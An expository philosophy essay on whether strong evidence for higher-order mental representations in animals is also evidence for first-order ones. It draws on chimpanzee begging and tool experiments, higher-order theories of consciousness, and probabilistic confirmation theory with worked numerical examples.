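# Whether evidence for higher-order representations is evidence for first-order ones, and why the inference runs only one way

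## The claim and the debate it comes from

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have long disagreed about how much they can infer about an animal's mind from its behavior. In a standard example, a chimpanzee that wants food holds out its hand to a caretaker who faces it, but not to one who has turned her back. The chimpanzee may be responding only to a face and a posture, having learned that people who stand that way hand over food. Or it may respond to these and also understand that the caretaker facing it can see the gesture. Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, proposed as a general rule that strong evidence that an animal has the more abstract kind of understanding is also strong evidence that it has the simpler kind, but that the reverse does not hold. The philosopher Nancy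 Salay disputed the reasoning behind this rule in *Accepting the Povinelli-Henley Challenge* (2022).

### The terms, applied to the begging chimpanzee

Both sides put the question in terms of representations. A representation stands in for something else, which according to Salay means that it causes at least some of the effects the thing itself would cause if present. Suppose the chimpanzee glances away from the two caretakers, then turns back and reaches towards the correct one. Some state in its brain has kept track of where each stood, and most psychologists would call that state a representation.

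A first-order representation is an internal state that stands for objects, events or relations the animal can detect directly, such as a face turned towards it. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, stresses that such states are already abstract. A chimpanzee that has learned to rake in an apple with a stick does not have to relearn the task when the stick is thicker or the apple is green. Similarly, "a face turned towards me" covers many faces at many distances. A higher-order representation is an internal state about roles, relations between relations, unobservable causes or other mental states. In the begging case, it would be about the caretaker's seeing, a mental state that nobody else can observe directly, although they can observe the caretaker's eyes.

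To reliably choose correctly, the chimpanzee must register posture, the face, or some other visible sign of which way each person is turned. Registering the sign is necessary but not sufficient by itself, because a chimpanzee that had never learned what tends to follow from it would still choose at random. Together with that learning, it may be sufficient to produce the choice without any idea of seeing. If first-order representations are sufficient in this way, higher-order ones are not necessary to explain the choice, though the animal might still have them.

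One statement, A, *entails* another, B, when A cannot be true while B is false. The statement that the chimpanzee begged from the caretaker facing it entails that it begged, but not that it represented her as seeing, because an animal that tracked only her posture would have done the same thing. Salay disagrees with Povinelli and Henley about a less obvious entailment: that a chimpanzee which represents the caretaker as seeing must also have first-order representations, such as of her face or posture, because it has no other way to work out that she sees.

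Entailment is a much stricter relation than evidence. Strong evidence makes a hypothesis highly probable but can leave room for error. Fifty correct choices in a row would leave little doubt that the chimpanzee registers which way people face, but they could still be luck.

### From Sarah's photographs to the rope experiments

The modern debate starts with Premack and Woodruff's *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?* (1978). By a theory of mind they meant imputing mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because such states are not directly observable and can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tasks. She watched four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the cage, or lay outside it with a box in the way, which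 in one tape was full of cement blocks. In each case the trainer froze the last five seconds, offered her two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room while she chose.

Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff favoured the view that she thought the actor wanted the banana and knew how to get it. Every object appeared in every scene, so they could rule out that she had matched objects in the photograph to objects in the film. She might still have been completing a familiar sequence, because although she had never used a stick to reach a banana, she had reached for things and climbed up to things in her own cage. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this first experiment could not decide between the interpretations, and they described other experiments that might.

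Povinelli and his colleague Timothy Eddy narrowed the question to one mental state, seeing, in experiments published from 1996 onwards. Seven young chimpanzees could beg for food from two familiar caretakers at a time, only one of whom could see them. When one caretaker faced the animal and the other faced away, the chimpanzees begged from the one facing them from the start. Povinelli recalls that he and Eddy did not consider this good evidence that the animals understood seeing. The animals might have known that the person could see them, or only that a person facing them would hand over food. The experimenters therefore separated cues that normally go together. In some tests, one caretaker wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. In others, one had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket on her shoulder. The chimpanzees at first showed no preference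 for the person who could see. Povinelli (2004) reports in *Of apes & men* that two-year-old children passed the blindfold test.

The apes failed even though they were generally sensitive to eyes and faces. They usually learned each new contrast within 4 to 20 trials. In other experiments from the same years, the same animals followed a person's gaze, and where they looked depended on whether a barrier in the way was opaque or transparent. Povinelli thought at the time that they reasoned well about visible features but not at all about seeing, because the way they carried their learning from one condition to the next matched a model based on posture, face and eyes.

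Povinelli's 2000 book *Folk Physics for Apes* extended this picture from social life to tools. He argued that chimpanzees reason very well about objects and events they can perceive but know little, if anything, about unobservable things such as gravity or force. He said that each unobservable thing has an observable "ambassador", such as the downward path of a falling object for gravity or the strain in muscle and tendon for weight. In one test, the chimpanzees learned to drag in a platform of food by hooking a ring with a tool. When they then had to choose between a tool that was really connected to its load and one that merely touched it, they generally treated any contact as enough.

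Until then, the case against higher-order representation in chimpanzees had rested on what they failed to do. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) made a more radical argument in *Chimpanzee minds* and developed it in *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2004). They now held that success would have proved no more than failure did. Even if the chimpanzees had preferred the caretaker with the bucket on her shoulder, they could have done so because they had had ample chance to learn how people behave when something covers their faces. Povinelli and Vonk called such learned categories of conduct "behavioural abstractions". They argued that anyone who credits a chimpanzee with thoughts about seeing must also credit it with behavioural abstractions, and that the abstractions alone could have produced the preference. Povinelli later wrote that he had merely blinked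 when a philosopher put much the same worry to him after a lecture in Boston.

In 2003 the two still thought a better test was possible. A chimpanzee would learn, by wearing two buckets, that it could see through the blue one but not the red one. It would then see, for the first time, other people wearing the buckets. If it begged from the person in blue, it would have had to extend its own experience to someone else. The general argument is that higher-order states need first-order ones, and the first-order states are enough to produce the observed behaviour, so the behaviour cannot show that the higher-order states are present. This became known as the logical problem, though Povinelli prefers to call it the Asymmetric Dependency Problem.

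Many researchers were unpersuaded. Reviewing the field thirty years after Premack and Woodruff, Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence from several kinds of experiment that chimpanzees understand the goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs. In a direct reply to Povinelli and Vonk, the philosopher Kristin Andrews (2005) noted that on their view humans, too, predict behaviour using behavioural abstractions. That is a fair description, and it means that human behaviour alone does not reveal which system is at work either. By 2020 opinion appeared to have moved away from Povinelli. Vonk (2020) observed that researchers seemed more willing than before to ascribe higher-order processes to animals, including crows and dogs, although some remained sceptical. Experiments on the question continue. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing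 when attention is engaged* (2026), experimenters combined pointing with calls of the animal's name and food grunts. They hypothesised that a chimpanzee whose attention they had caught would be more likely to infer that the human meant to communicate.

Meanwhile the debate had expanded beyond mental states. In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that human and animal minds differ across nearly every domain of thought, including tool use, spatial reasoning and analogy. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The analogy depends on how the things are related and the role each plays, rather than on what they look like. According to their relational reinterpretation hypothesis, only humans can systematically reinterpret the relations they perceive as higher-order relations of this sort.

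In their 2020 paper, Povinelli and Henley applied the argument to tool use again. Seven adult chimpanzees had to pull in a block of wood carrying food, using a rope draped around a peg on the block. When the experimenters tied the rope into a loop, the chimpanzees succeeded every time. An untied rope slid off the peg unless the chimpanzee grasped both ends, and most of them needed a few attempts to master this. Povinelli and Henley were impressed, but concluded that no possible pattern of results, not even perfect performance from the first trial, could have shown that the chimpanzees represented the transfer of force.

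### What the two sides wrote

Early in that paper, Povinelli and Henley remark that an animal can keep track of falling objects without representing gravity, much as a machine can compute without knowing what arithmetic is. Higher-order representations, they say, do "by necessity" entail first-order ones. In the disputed sentence, they conclude that "strong evidence for higher-order representations in a cognitive system is strong evidence for ...". Ten pages later they reword the second half, calling evidence of a first-order ability "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of higher-order reasoning.

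Salay quotes the sentence and writes in a footnote that "strong evidence for does not imply necessarily entails", adding that entailment is the conclusion Povinelli and Henley draw. The logical point is correct, since dark clouds may be strong evidence of rain without entailing it. But the footnote reverses the order of the 2020 paper's argument. Povinelli and Henley first assert the entailment and then derive the rule about evidence from it, so the footnote by itself does not refute the rule.

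Salay later makes a stronger objection, denying that higher-order representations entail first-order ones. In her view, inner states come to represent things only within a wider practice of using words and other shared signs, so higher-order thinking does not guarantee first-order representations inside the head. If she is right, the original argument for the rule fails. The rule could still hold for another reason, for instance if every animal that has higher-order representations also happens to have first-order ones. Her paper also restates the rule as a claim about levels of explanation, with necessity running "from the top-down, not the bottom-up". This differs from a claim about orders of representation and needs its own defence. She agrees with her opponents that clever tool tasks cannot provide evidence of higher-order capacities.

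The exchange mixes questions that need different kinds of answers. Whether a higher-order representation requires a first-order one depends on what such representations are and how minds build them, so counting correct choices in experiments will not settle it. Povinelli treats the requirement as true by definition for any theory that explains thought through representations. A critic can accept that the requirement holds for those theories but doubt that the theories are correct.

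Whether evidence for the higher-order hypothesis is also evidence for the first-order one is a question about probability. If the higher-order hypothesis entails the first-order one, an observer who is nearly certain that the chimpanzee represents the caretaker as seeing must be at least as certain that it has first-order representations. But Povinelli and Henley hold that experiments of the usual kind never make anyone nearly certain that the chimpanzee represents the caretaker as seeing. The rule could therefore be sound but almost never apply in the study of apes.

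The example of the two caretakers best shows why the inference does not also run from first-order to higher-order representations. A chimpanzee that represents seeing would beg from the caretaker who faces it, and so would a chimpanzee that represents only posture. The choice can therefore make it almost certain that the animal registers posture while leaving it very uncertain whether it registers anything more. The choice may still be some evidence for the higher-order hypothesis, since evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis without making it probable. In their sentence, Povinelli and Henley deny only that strong evidence for the first-order hypothesis is strong evidence for the higher-order one.

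People who evaluate neural networks must also use a system's answers, or measurements of its internal activity, to judge what it represents and whether success at a complex task guarantees the simpler abilities the task seems to need. Salay draws this comparison herself, arguing that a simple machine-learning classifier can respond correctly to a kind of object even though nothing inside it functions as a representation of that kind.

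## Kinds of higher-order representation and what each one requires

Whether a higher-order representation requires a first-order one depends on what "higher-order" means, and psychologists who study animals use the word differently from philosophers who study consciousness. Povinelli lists force, gravity and weight as higher-order ideas alongside belief and desire. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, reserve the word for states that represent other mental states, and call any state that represents objects or properties in the world first-order. A thought about gravity is first-order by their definition, because gravity is a feature of the world. A chimpanzee that understood gravity but had no notion of minds would therefore have higher-order representations only in Povinelli's sense.

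### Four meanings of "higher-order"

Penn and colleagues use "higher-order representation" for thought about relations and roles. This includes grouping things by structure rather than appearance, finding analogies between relations that look nothing alike, and distinguishing the role something plays from the thing that plays it. The first-order representations it requires are those of the relations being compared. To draw an analogy between a nest and a doghouse, a child has to represent both the bird living in the nest and the dog living in the doghouse.

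Penn and colleagues add that the thinker must keep those relations available while comparing them, and they use this condition to discount a well-known test. The animal sees a pair of identical items, AA, and must choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If it sees the mixed pair EF, it must choose GH over JJ. An animal could pass by comparing relations, but it could also pass by judging how varied each display is overall and picking the one with a similar degree of variety. That overall measure doesn't specify which items match. Penn and colleagues therefore accept that such an animal performs a kind of higher-order operation, but deny that it represents a relation between relations.

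They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the task with arrays of sixteen icons, either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people's performance hardly changed. The baboons fell to chance when the two icons differed, but did as well as before when they were the same. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, accounts for this pattern. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits and two different icons have 1 bit, while identical icons have 0 bits however many there are. Shrinking the array therefore brings the entropy of the "different" displays close to that of the "same" ones.

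Penn and colleagues also count ideas of unobservable causes as higher-order, but these ideas do not contain other relations the way an analogy does. The nearest first-order counterpart of an idea of force would be a representation of some sign of force, such as a visible push or a strain in the arm. People can think about a force without any such sign, for instance when they wonder whether two magnets in a sealed box attract each other.

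The dispute over begging chimpanzees concerns another kind of higher-order representation, that of someone else's mental state. If a chimpanzee thought that a caretaker could see, the matching first-order representation might be its representation of her face and posture, from which it works out that she sees. This is the representation Povinelli has in mind. Another candidate is an experience of seeing that the chimpanzee has had itself and now attributes to her. But the thought would be about the caretaker's own perception, which is not in the chimpanzee's mind and need not exist, since the chimpanzee could be wrong about her.

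People also represent their own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes patients with blindsight, who have lost part of the primary visual cortex and seem blind in one region of their visual field. When experimenters ask them to guess whether that region contains an X or an O, they are remarkably accurate. A patient who learns her score may conclude that she has been perceiving the letters. Her conclusion is a higher-order representation, and the perception is the matching first-order state. If the experimenter had made up the score, she would have drawn the same conclusion without having perceived the letters. A language model's reports on its own states could be wrong in a similar way.

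The patient's conclusion does not make her consciously see the letters. Philosophers who hold higher-order theories of consciousness think that a more immediate kind of self-representation would. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) observe that nobody would call a pain conscious if the person in pain was wholly unaware of it. They conclude that a mental state counts as conscious if the person has the right sort of awareness of being in it, which they call the transitivity principle. The awareness must seem direct. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that she is jealous becomes aware of her jealousy, but it may remain unconscious.

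In David Rosenthal's version of the theory, this awareness consists of a higher-order thought, such as "I am seeing red", and the matching first-order state is the perception of red. The higher-order thought is usually not conscious, because that would require a further thought about it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, also distinguishes this awareness from metacognition, the ability to monitor and assess what one knows. For example, someone may give up on a problem and have the solution come to mind later. Rosenthal holds that she must have been monitoring her own thinking for relevance without being aware of it.

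First-order states can occur without thoughts of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient, D.F., who had damage to both temporal lobes. She did no better than chance at saying which way a letter-box was oriented, but she could post a letter through a similar slot almost normally. Theorists disagree about whether to call her perception of the slot unconscious, but on any of their accounts, her brain registered its angle and guided her hand though she couldn't report it.

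### What "requires" can mean

Claims that higher-order representations require first-order ones also differ in strength. The weakest, the minimal requirement, is that a mind with higher-order representations must have first-order representations of some kind. The matching requirement is that the mind must have first-order representations of the corresponding kind, so that only a creature that sees could think about seeing. The strictest, the pairing requirement, is that each higher-order state must occur together with the particular first-order state it is about, so that nobody could think "I am seeing red" without perceiving red at that moment.

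Requirements can also hold for different reasons. By definition, an analogy requires the relations it compares. Other requirements concern only how a mind acquires an idea. According to Lau and Brown, Rosenthal thinks that people need first-order states to acquire the concepts they use in higher-order thoughts, but that someone who already has the concept of seeing red can think she is seeing red when she is not. Still other requirements concern the input a mind needs on a given occasion. A chimpanzee that already had the idea of seeing would still have to register something about a particular caretaker at that moment to tell whether she sees.

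Povinelli's view that the requirement holds by definition is convincing for analogies, because an analogy contains the relations it compares. It is less convincing for thoughts about other minds. An animal may have to notice another individual's face to judge that the individual sees, but this depends on how the animal gets its information and doesn't follow from any definition of "seeing".

### Beliefs and senses the thinker lacks

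People can attribute beliefs to others that they do not hold themselves. Suppose a keeper moves some bananas from a red box to a blue one while her colleague is out. She thinks he believes the bananas are in the red box, but she does not believe this herself. To attribute this belief to him, she still needs to be able to think of bananas, boxes, and one thing being inside another. Sometimes even that is unnecessary. A patient can think that her doctor knows what is wrong with her while having no idea herself what it is.

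The pairing requirement therefore fails for thoughts about other minds. Someone could still defend the matching requirement by pointing out that the keeper has beliefs of her own and may understand her colleague's by analogy. People blind from birth are a harder test, because they have no visual experience to draw an analogy from.

Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, scanned blind and sighted adults as they listened to stories about what people thought. The same brain regions responded in both groups, including when the characters had formed their beliefs by seeing. Jorie Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, then found that in both adults born blind and sighted adults, the pattern of activity within one of these regions, the right temporo-parietal junction, differed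 according to whether a character had seen or heard something.

Activity that differs between stories of seeing and stories of hearing does not show how well the listener understands either, but later evidence from language helps. Bedny and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked people to judge how similar in meaning pairs of verbs were. For verbs of sight, such as "peek", the judgements of blind and sighted speakers were indistinguishable. Blind speakers may have learned these distinctions from the way sighted people talk. If so, they learned about sight without seeing, which counts against the matching requirement.

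A blind person may not know what it is like to see red, but to predict that someone with a bucket over their head will miss a silent gesture, she only needs to know what seeing allows people to do. In 2003, Povinelli and Vonk proposed a two-bucket test to find out whether a chimpanzee would extend its own experience of seeing to others. The evidence from blindness suggests that, at least for humans with language, extending one's own experience is not the only way to arrive at the idea that others see.

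### Higher-order thoughts without a target

The pairing requirement is most plausible for thoughts about one's own current experience, since the thought and its object would be in the same mind. Weisberg and Rosenthal test it with the case of a woman who thinks "I am seeing red". She may be seeing red, seeing green, or in no visual state at all, in which case her thought has no target. Rosenthal holds that her experience would be the same in all three cases. He regards consciousness as the way one's mental life appears to one, and thinks the higher-order thought alone determines that appearance.

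In 2011 the philosopher Ned Block objected that this makes the theory incoherent. If the woman with no visual state has an experience just like seeing red, she must be in some conscious state. It cannot be a perception of red, because she has none, and it cannot be the higher-order thought, because on the theory a state is conscious only if its owner is aware of being in it, and she is not aware of having the thought. She would therefore both be and not be in a conscious state. Block aimed this objection at what he calls ambitious theories, which are meant to explain what it is like to have an experience, rather than at modest ones, which would explain only what it is for someone to be aware of a mental state.

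Rosenthal replied that a state can be conscious without existing, because calling it conscious means only that the higher-order thought describes the person as being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal compare this to Macbeth, who is in a sense aware of a dagger that is not there. Lau and Brown give the example of a complaint letter that a colleague never wrote. Someone who believed the letter existed can still say what they thought it was about. Lau and Brown report that some readers find this way of talking perfectly sensible, while others find it unacceptable.

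Jonah Wilberg suggested a simpler answer in 2010: a thought without a target produces no conscious state. Berger, in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, objects that the woman would sincerely report seeing red, and that both common sense and experimental practice treat such reports as evidence of conscious experience. He prefers to say that consciousness belongs to the person, not the state, so the state's absence creates no contradiction. Richard Brown, who co-wrote the paper with Hakwan Lau, identifies the experience with the higher-order state itself. Weisberg and Rosenthal complain that there would then be nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain.

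The dispute is not settled. Weisberg (2011) readily accepted Block's charge of abusing the notion of "what it's like", but argued that his own notion is the one that matters for a theory of consciousness. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, Farrell considers the same objection and concludes that ambitious higher-order theories fail.

Who is right about consciousness hardly matters to the question of dependence, though. Rosenthal, Wilberg and Brown disagree about what a targetless thought does for the person who has it, but they all allow that someone could have one, and Block's objection supposes that someone does. Rocco Gennaro offers better support for the pairing requirement. He suggests that the brain may be unable to form a higher-order thought without feedback from the state it is about. If he is right, the requirement holds because of how brains work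 and not by definition. Uriah Kriegel treats the perception and the awareness of it as parts of a single conscious state, so there is no conscious state if either is missing. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that this doesn't explain why the awareness could not occur by itself.

### The search for real cases

Rosenthal points out that his theory allows for targetless thoughts but does not predict any. Whether they occur is a matter for experiment, and Lau and Brown looked for cases in which people have experiences but the first-order representations are missing or too weak to explain them. To do so, they identified first-order representations with activity in the early sensory areas, and higher-order ones with activity in the prefrontal and perhaps the parietal cortex.

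Their most dramatic case is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome. People with the syndrome have vivid visual hallucinations of faces, familiar people or elaborate geometrical designs, but are otherwise mentally intact. They describe the hallucinations lucidly and accept that a visual deficit causes them. In the rare form, the hallucinations follow damage to the primary visual cortex. Block had favoured the view that conscious vision depends on signals returning to this area from later stages of visual processing. If that were right, these patients would have visual experiences without the first-order states that such experiences need.

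However, none of these patients had damage to the whole visual cortex. Lau and Brown acknowledge that the surviving visual areas could represent the faces and shapes the patients report, and that Block could argue that the first-order representations are located there. The cases are therefore good evidence that people can have visual experiences without an intact primary visual cortex, but much weaker evidence that they can have them without first-order representations.

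Lau and Brown's laboratory case comes from an experiment that Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues published in 2011. Participants saw weak striped patterns in places they were attending to and stronger ones in places they were not, with the contrast adjusted until they performed equally well in both. The researchers measured performance by d′, the difference between the average internal signal with and without a pattern, divided by the spread of the signal. Participants still reported a pattern more often in the unattended places, whether or not one was there. When asked which way the stripes tilted, they rated the unattended patterns as more visible but were no better at judging the tilt.

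Rahnev and colleagues explained this with a model in which inattention makes the internal signal fluctuate more, while people apply the same threshold everywhere. In an invented example, the signal in the attended place averages 0 without a pattern and 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1. In the unattended place, the averages are 0 and 2 and the standard deviation is 2, so d′ is 1 in both places. Someone who reports a pattern whenever the signal exceeds 1.5 will detect about 31% of the patterns in the attended place and 60% of those in the unattended one. Her false alarm rate will also be higher in the unattended place, at about 23% compared with 7%.

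Lau and Brown argue that to set such a threshold, the brain must represent properties of its own first-order states, such as the usual level and variability of their signals. If they are right, this is a higher-order representation that exaggerates what the first-order one supplies but does not replace it, because in the model the person reports a pattern only when a first-order signal crosses the threshold. A sceptic may also suspect that inattention changes only what people say, not what they experience. Lau and Brown answer that the effect appeared in both detection and visibility ratings, and that it persisted when the experimenters encouraged people to avoid bias and gave them feedback after every trial.

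Lau and Brown's remaining example is ordinary peripheral vision, which seems colourful and fairly detailed although the retina may not supply enough information for that. They admit that this is the least decisive of their cases, since it relies on introspection. It leads them to a compromise in which the first-order and higher-order states jointly determine an experience. The higher-order state would represent something like "I am vividly perceiving whatever state F represents", and F, the first-order state, would supply the particular shade of red. Without F, the person would have an experience of colour without experiencing any particular colour, and Lau and Brown suspect that peripheral vision is often like this. On this view a full experience requires F, but the higher-order state can still occur without it.

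Rosenthal relies more on change blindness, in which people fail to notice an obvious change in something they are looking at. A person may seem to see the object as it was before, although there is good evidence that her visual system has registered the new feature. Her awareness of her own perception is then inaccurate. Rosenthal argues that a thought with no target is a special case of the same error. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but the people in these experiments perceive the object, so the experiments don't include an example of a targetless thought.

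### How much dependence is left

The pairing requirement is therefore false for thoughts about other people, and for thoughts about one's own experience it is at best a fact about how human brains happen to work. The minimal requirement is better supported, because the hallucinating patients and the adults born blind all have many first-order representations, from hearing and touch if not from sight. Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that no higher-order thought is truly empty, because it is always about the thinker, who is always in some other state that the thought misdescribes.

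This does not make the minimal requirement true by definition. The meaning of "a thought about a mental state" does not rule out a creature with one such thought and no perceptions. Such a creature is hard to believe in because every known animal learns through its senses and applies what it has learned to what it perceives. Salay, however, doubts that higher-order thinking guarantees first-order representations in the head at all. Except in the case of analogies, then, the step from higher-order to first-order representation rests on a very well-supported generalisation about how minds develop and work, not on the entailment that Povinelli and Henley assert.

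The generalisation also supports a weaker conclusion than their rule appears to. Strong evidence that a woman born blind understands seeing is no evidence that she has visual representations. Similarly, a chimpanzee that represents a caretaker as seeing must have detected something about her, but it could be her posture, her eyes or the direction of her voice. To find out which cue the chimpanzee uses, experimenters have to separate them, as Povinelli and Eddy did with blindfolds and buckets.

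## What probability theory says about evidence for a thing and for what it requires

Povinelli and Henley's rule compares two hypotheses about the same animal. Let H be the hypothesis that it has higher-order representations and F the hypothesis that it has first-order ones. E is evidence, such as an experimental result, and "P(H given E)" is the probability a reasonable person would assign to H after learning E. What probability theory implies about the rule depends on how H and F are connected. H entails F in the case of analogies, but for thoughts about what somebody else sees, the connection is only a well-supported generalisation, so the calculation changes.

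### Why high probability passes down

If H entails F, then F can be true in only two ways. Either the animal has both kinds of representation, or it has first-order representations and no higher-order ones, which is the first-order-only hypothesis. The two possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(F given E) = P(H given E) + P(first-order-only given E)

No probability is below zero, so P(F given E) ≥ P(H given E). If an experiment leaves a researcher 95% sure that a baboon can compare one relation with another, she must be at least 95% sure that it represents relations. The inequality holds for any evidence and any prior beliefs. If "strong evidence" means evidence that makes a hypothesis highly probable, then this half of the rule is a theorem, given the entailment. Strong evidence for H is strong evidence for F, wherever she draws the line for "highly probable".

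Under the same inequality, evidence that makes F improbable must make H at least as improbable, though H can remain improbable when F is probable. If experimenters found that an animal could not tell a pair of identical pictures from a pair of different ones, they could conclude that it does not match one such relation to another. Povinelli and Henley are therefore right that a first-order ability is necessary for the higher-order one.

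### When the requirement is only probable

Where the connection is only a generalisation, H could be true while F is false, and F can count only on the probability it shares with H:

P(F given E) ≥ P(H given E) × P(F given H and E)

If the evidence makes H 95% probable, and F would be 90% probable if H were true, then the probability of F is at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. It is at most 0.905, because the 5% chance that H is false can add no more than 0.05.

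This loss matters to anyone who accepts a hypothesis only when its probability is above a threshold. Suppose a researcher's threshold is 0.87. Her evidence may put H above it but F at only 0.855, even though she would accept F if she were certain of H. Roche and Shogenji (2014), in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, prove that high probability can fail to pass from one hypothesis to another in this way whenever the first does not entail the second.

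The 90% figure also has to be right for the particular case. Nearly everyone who understands what it is to see has visual representations, but if we know that a woman was born blind, the probability that she has them is close to zero.

### Why a rise in probability need not pass down

Evidence gives a hypothesis incremental support when it raises the hypothesis's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of a positive test for a very rare disease, which makes the patient more likely to have the disease than before, though she may still be unlikely to have it. Evidence can incrementally support H without incrementally supporting F, even when H entails F.

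An invented version of the matching task shows how this can happen. An animal sees the pair AA and chooses BB, which has the same relation, over AC, which shares a picture with the sample. An animal that compares relations would probably choose BB. An animal that represents the pictures and their relations but does not compare one relation with another would probably choose AC, because it contains a familiar picture. An animal that takes in nothing on the cards and always reaches to the left would choose BB on 40% of trials, because that is how often the experimenter puts BB there.

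| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of choosing BB if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| First-order-only | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Neither kind of representation | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| F (H or first-order-only) | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The last column is calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability it gives to the choice, then dividing by the sum of the three products. The products are 0.09, 0.06 and 0.12, and their sum is 0.27. The choice has more than tripled the probability of H and lowered that of F from 0.70 to 0.56. F fell because six-sevenths of its starting probability came from the first-order-only hypothesis, which the choice counts against most. F is still more probable than H, as the theorem requires.

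It helps to split the probability of H into two factors. When H entails F,

P(H given E) = P(F given E) × P(H given F and E)

Before the choice, the probability that the animal compares relations was 0.70 × 0.14 = 0.10. Afterwards it was 0.56 × 0.60 = 0.33. The choice lowered the first factor, the probability that the animal represents what is on the cards at all, from 0.70 to 0.56, but it raised the second, the probability that the animal also compares relations if it does, from 0.14 to 0.60.

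### Hempel's condition and Carnap's chess players

In 1945 Carl Hempel proposed that any theory of evidence must meet the special consequence condition, under which whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it. Sprenger (2020), in *Hempel and Confirmation Theory*, explains its appeal with an example from physics: evidence for Newton's law of gravitation ought to be evidence for Kepler's laws of planetary motion, since they are a special case of it.

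Rudolf Carnap showed in 1950 that the condition fails if confirming a hypothesis means raising its probability. Earman and Salmon (1992) retell his example in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*. Ten people, all equally likely to win, play in a chess tournament. The five locals are a junior man, two junior women and two senior men. The five from out of town are two junior men and three senior women. We then learn that a woman has won. Three of the five women are from out of town, so the probability that an out-of-towner won rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If an out-of-towner won, it follows that the winner was an out-of-towner or a senior. But the probability of this second claim falls from 7/10 to 3/5, because seven of the ten players are out-of-towners or seniors, but only three of the five women are.

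The same thing happens outside puzzles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone learns that a company's revenues have grown. This supports the hypothesis that revenues grew at every company in the sector, which entails that they grew at a particular rival. But the company may have taken customers from that rival, so the news can also make growth at the rival less likely.

Hempel's condition is correct if confirming a hypothesis means making it highly probable. But Hempel can't have meant that, because he also held that a single black raven confirms that all ravens are black. As Earman and Salmon point out, one bird does not normally make that hypothesis even 50% probable. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, cites Hempel as an example of a theorist who failed to distinguish making a hypothesis highly probable from raising its probability. Povinelli and Henley's sentence is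 open to the same confusion. Their rule holds if strong evidence for H makes H highly probable, but not if it merely raises H's probability a great deal.

### When a rise does pass down

Philosophers have since worked out when evidence that raises the probability of H must also raise that of F. The simplest case is when the evidence makes H more probable than F was before. F must always be at least as probable as H, so its probability must rise too. Matthew Kotzen calls this dragging, because H's probability pulls F's up with it.

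Suppose the animal in the matching task chooses BB on three separate trials, with the same probabilities each time. H rises from 0.10 to 0.33, 0.60 and 0.79. F falls from 0.70 to 0.56, then rises to 0.64 and 0.79. On the third trial H passes F's starting value of 0.70, so F must be above it too. Evidence that makes H highly probable will therefore usually support F in the incremental sense as well, unless F was already more probable than H has now become.

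The probability of F can also rise without dragging. Roche and Shogenji discuss an example of Kotzen's in which a detective thinks there is a 20% chance that the butler committed a murder and a 90% chance that someone on the mansion's staff did. New evidence raises the butler's figure to 30%. This is far below 90%, so dragging doesn't apply, but the detective may still have reason to suspect the staff more than before. That depends on how the evidence bears on the rest of the staff if the butler is innocent. Before the new evidence, the chance that another member of staff was guilty if the butler was innocent was 0.7/0.8, or 7/8. (Roche and Shogenji print 7/9, which does not fit the other figures.) If the new evidence leaves that chance unchanged, the probability that someone on the staff did it rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 7/8, or about 91%.

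Roche and Shogenji's screening-off condition requires that the evidence not count against F if H is false. They prefer it to the dragging condition because it is easier to check. A researcher using dragging must estimate P(H given E) and P(F) separately and compare them, while one using screening-off only has to ask whether the evidence makes F less likely if H is false. The matching task does not meet this condition. If the animal does not compare relations, the first choice of BB lowers the probability that it has first-order representations from 0.67 to 0.33.

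Testimony often meets the condition. Suppose a reliable colleague reports that a parrot can draw analogies. Someone who already knew whether it could would learn nothing more from the report about whether it represents relations. The report therefore raises the probability that the parrot represents relations. But it supports this conclusion less than it supports the claim about analogies, because, as Shogenji and Roche (2014) prove in *Dwindling Confirmation*, support weakens with each further step in a chain under screening-off.

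Even very strong evidence for H can slightly lower the probability of F. Fred Dretske gave the example of a zoo visitor who sees a striped, horse-like animal in a pen and thinks it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that the pen holds a zebra, gives a painted mule a 1% chance, and assigns the remaining 9% to animals that look quite different. The stripes rule out those other animals, so the probability of a zebra rises to 98.9%. But the probability of a painted mule also rises, from 1% to 1.1%, so the probability that the animal is *not* a painted mule falls from 99% to 98.9%. She can still be confident that it is not a painted mule, but not because of the stripes.

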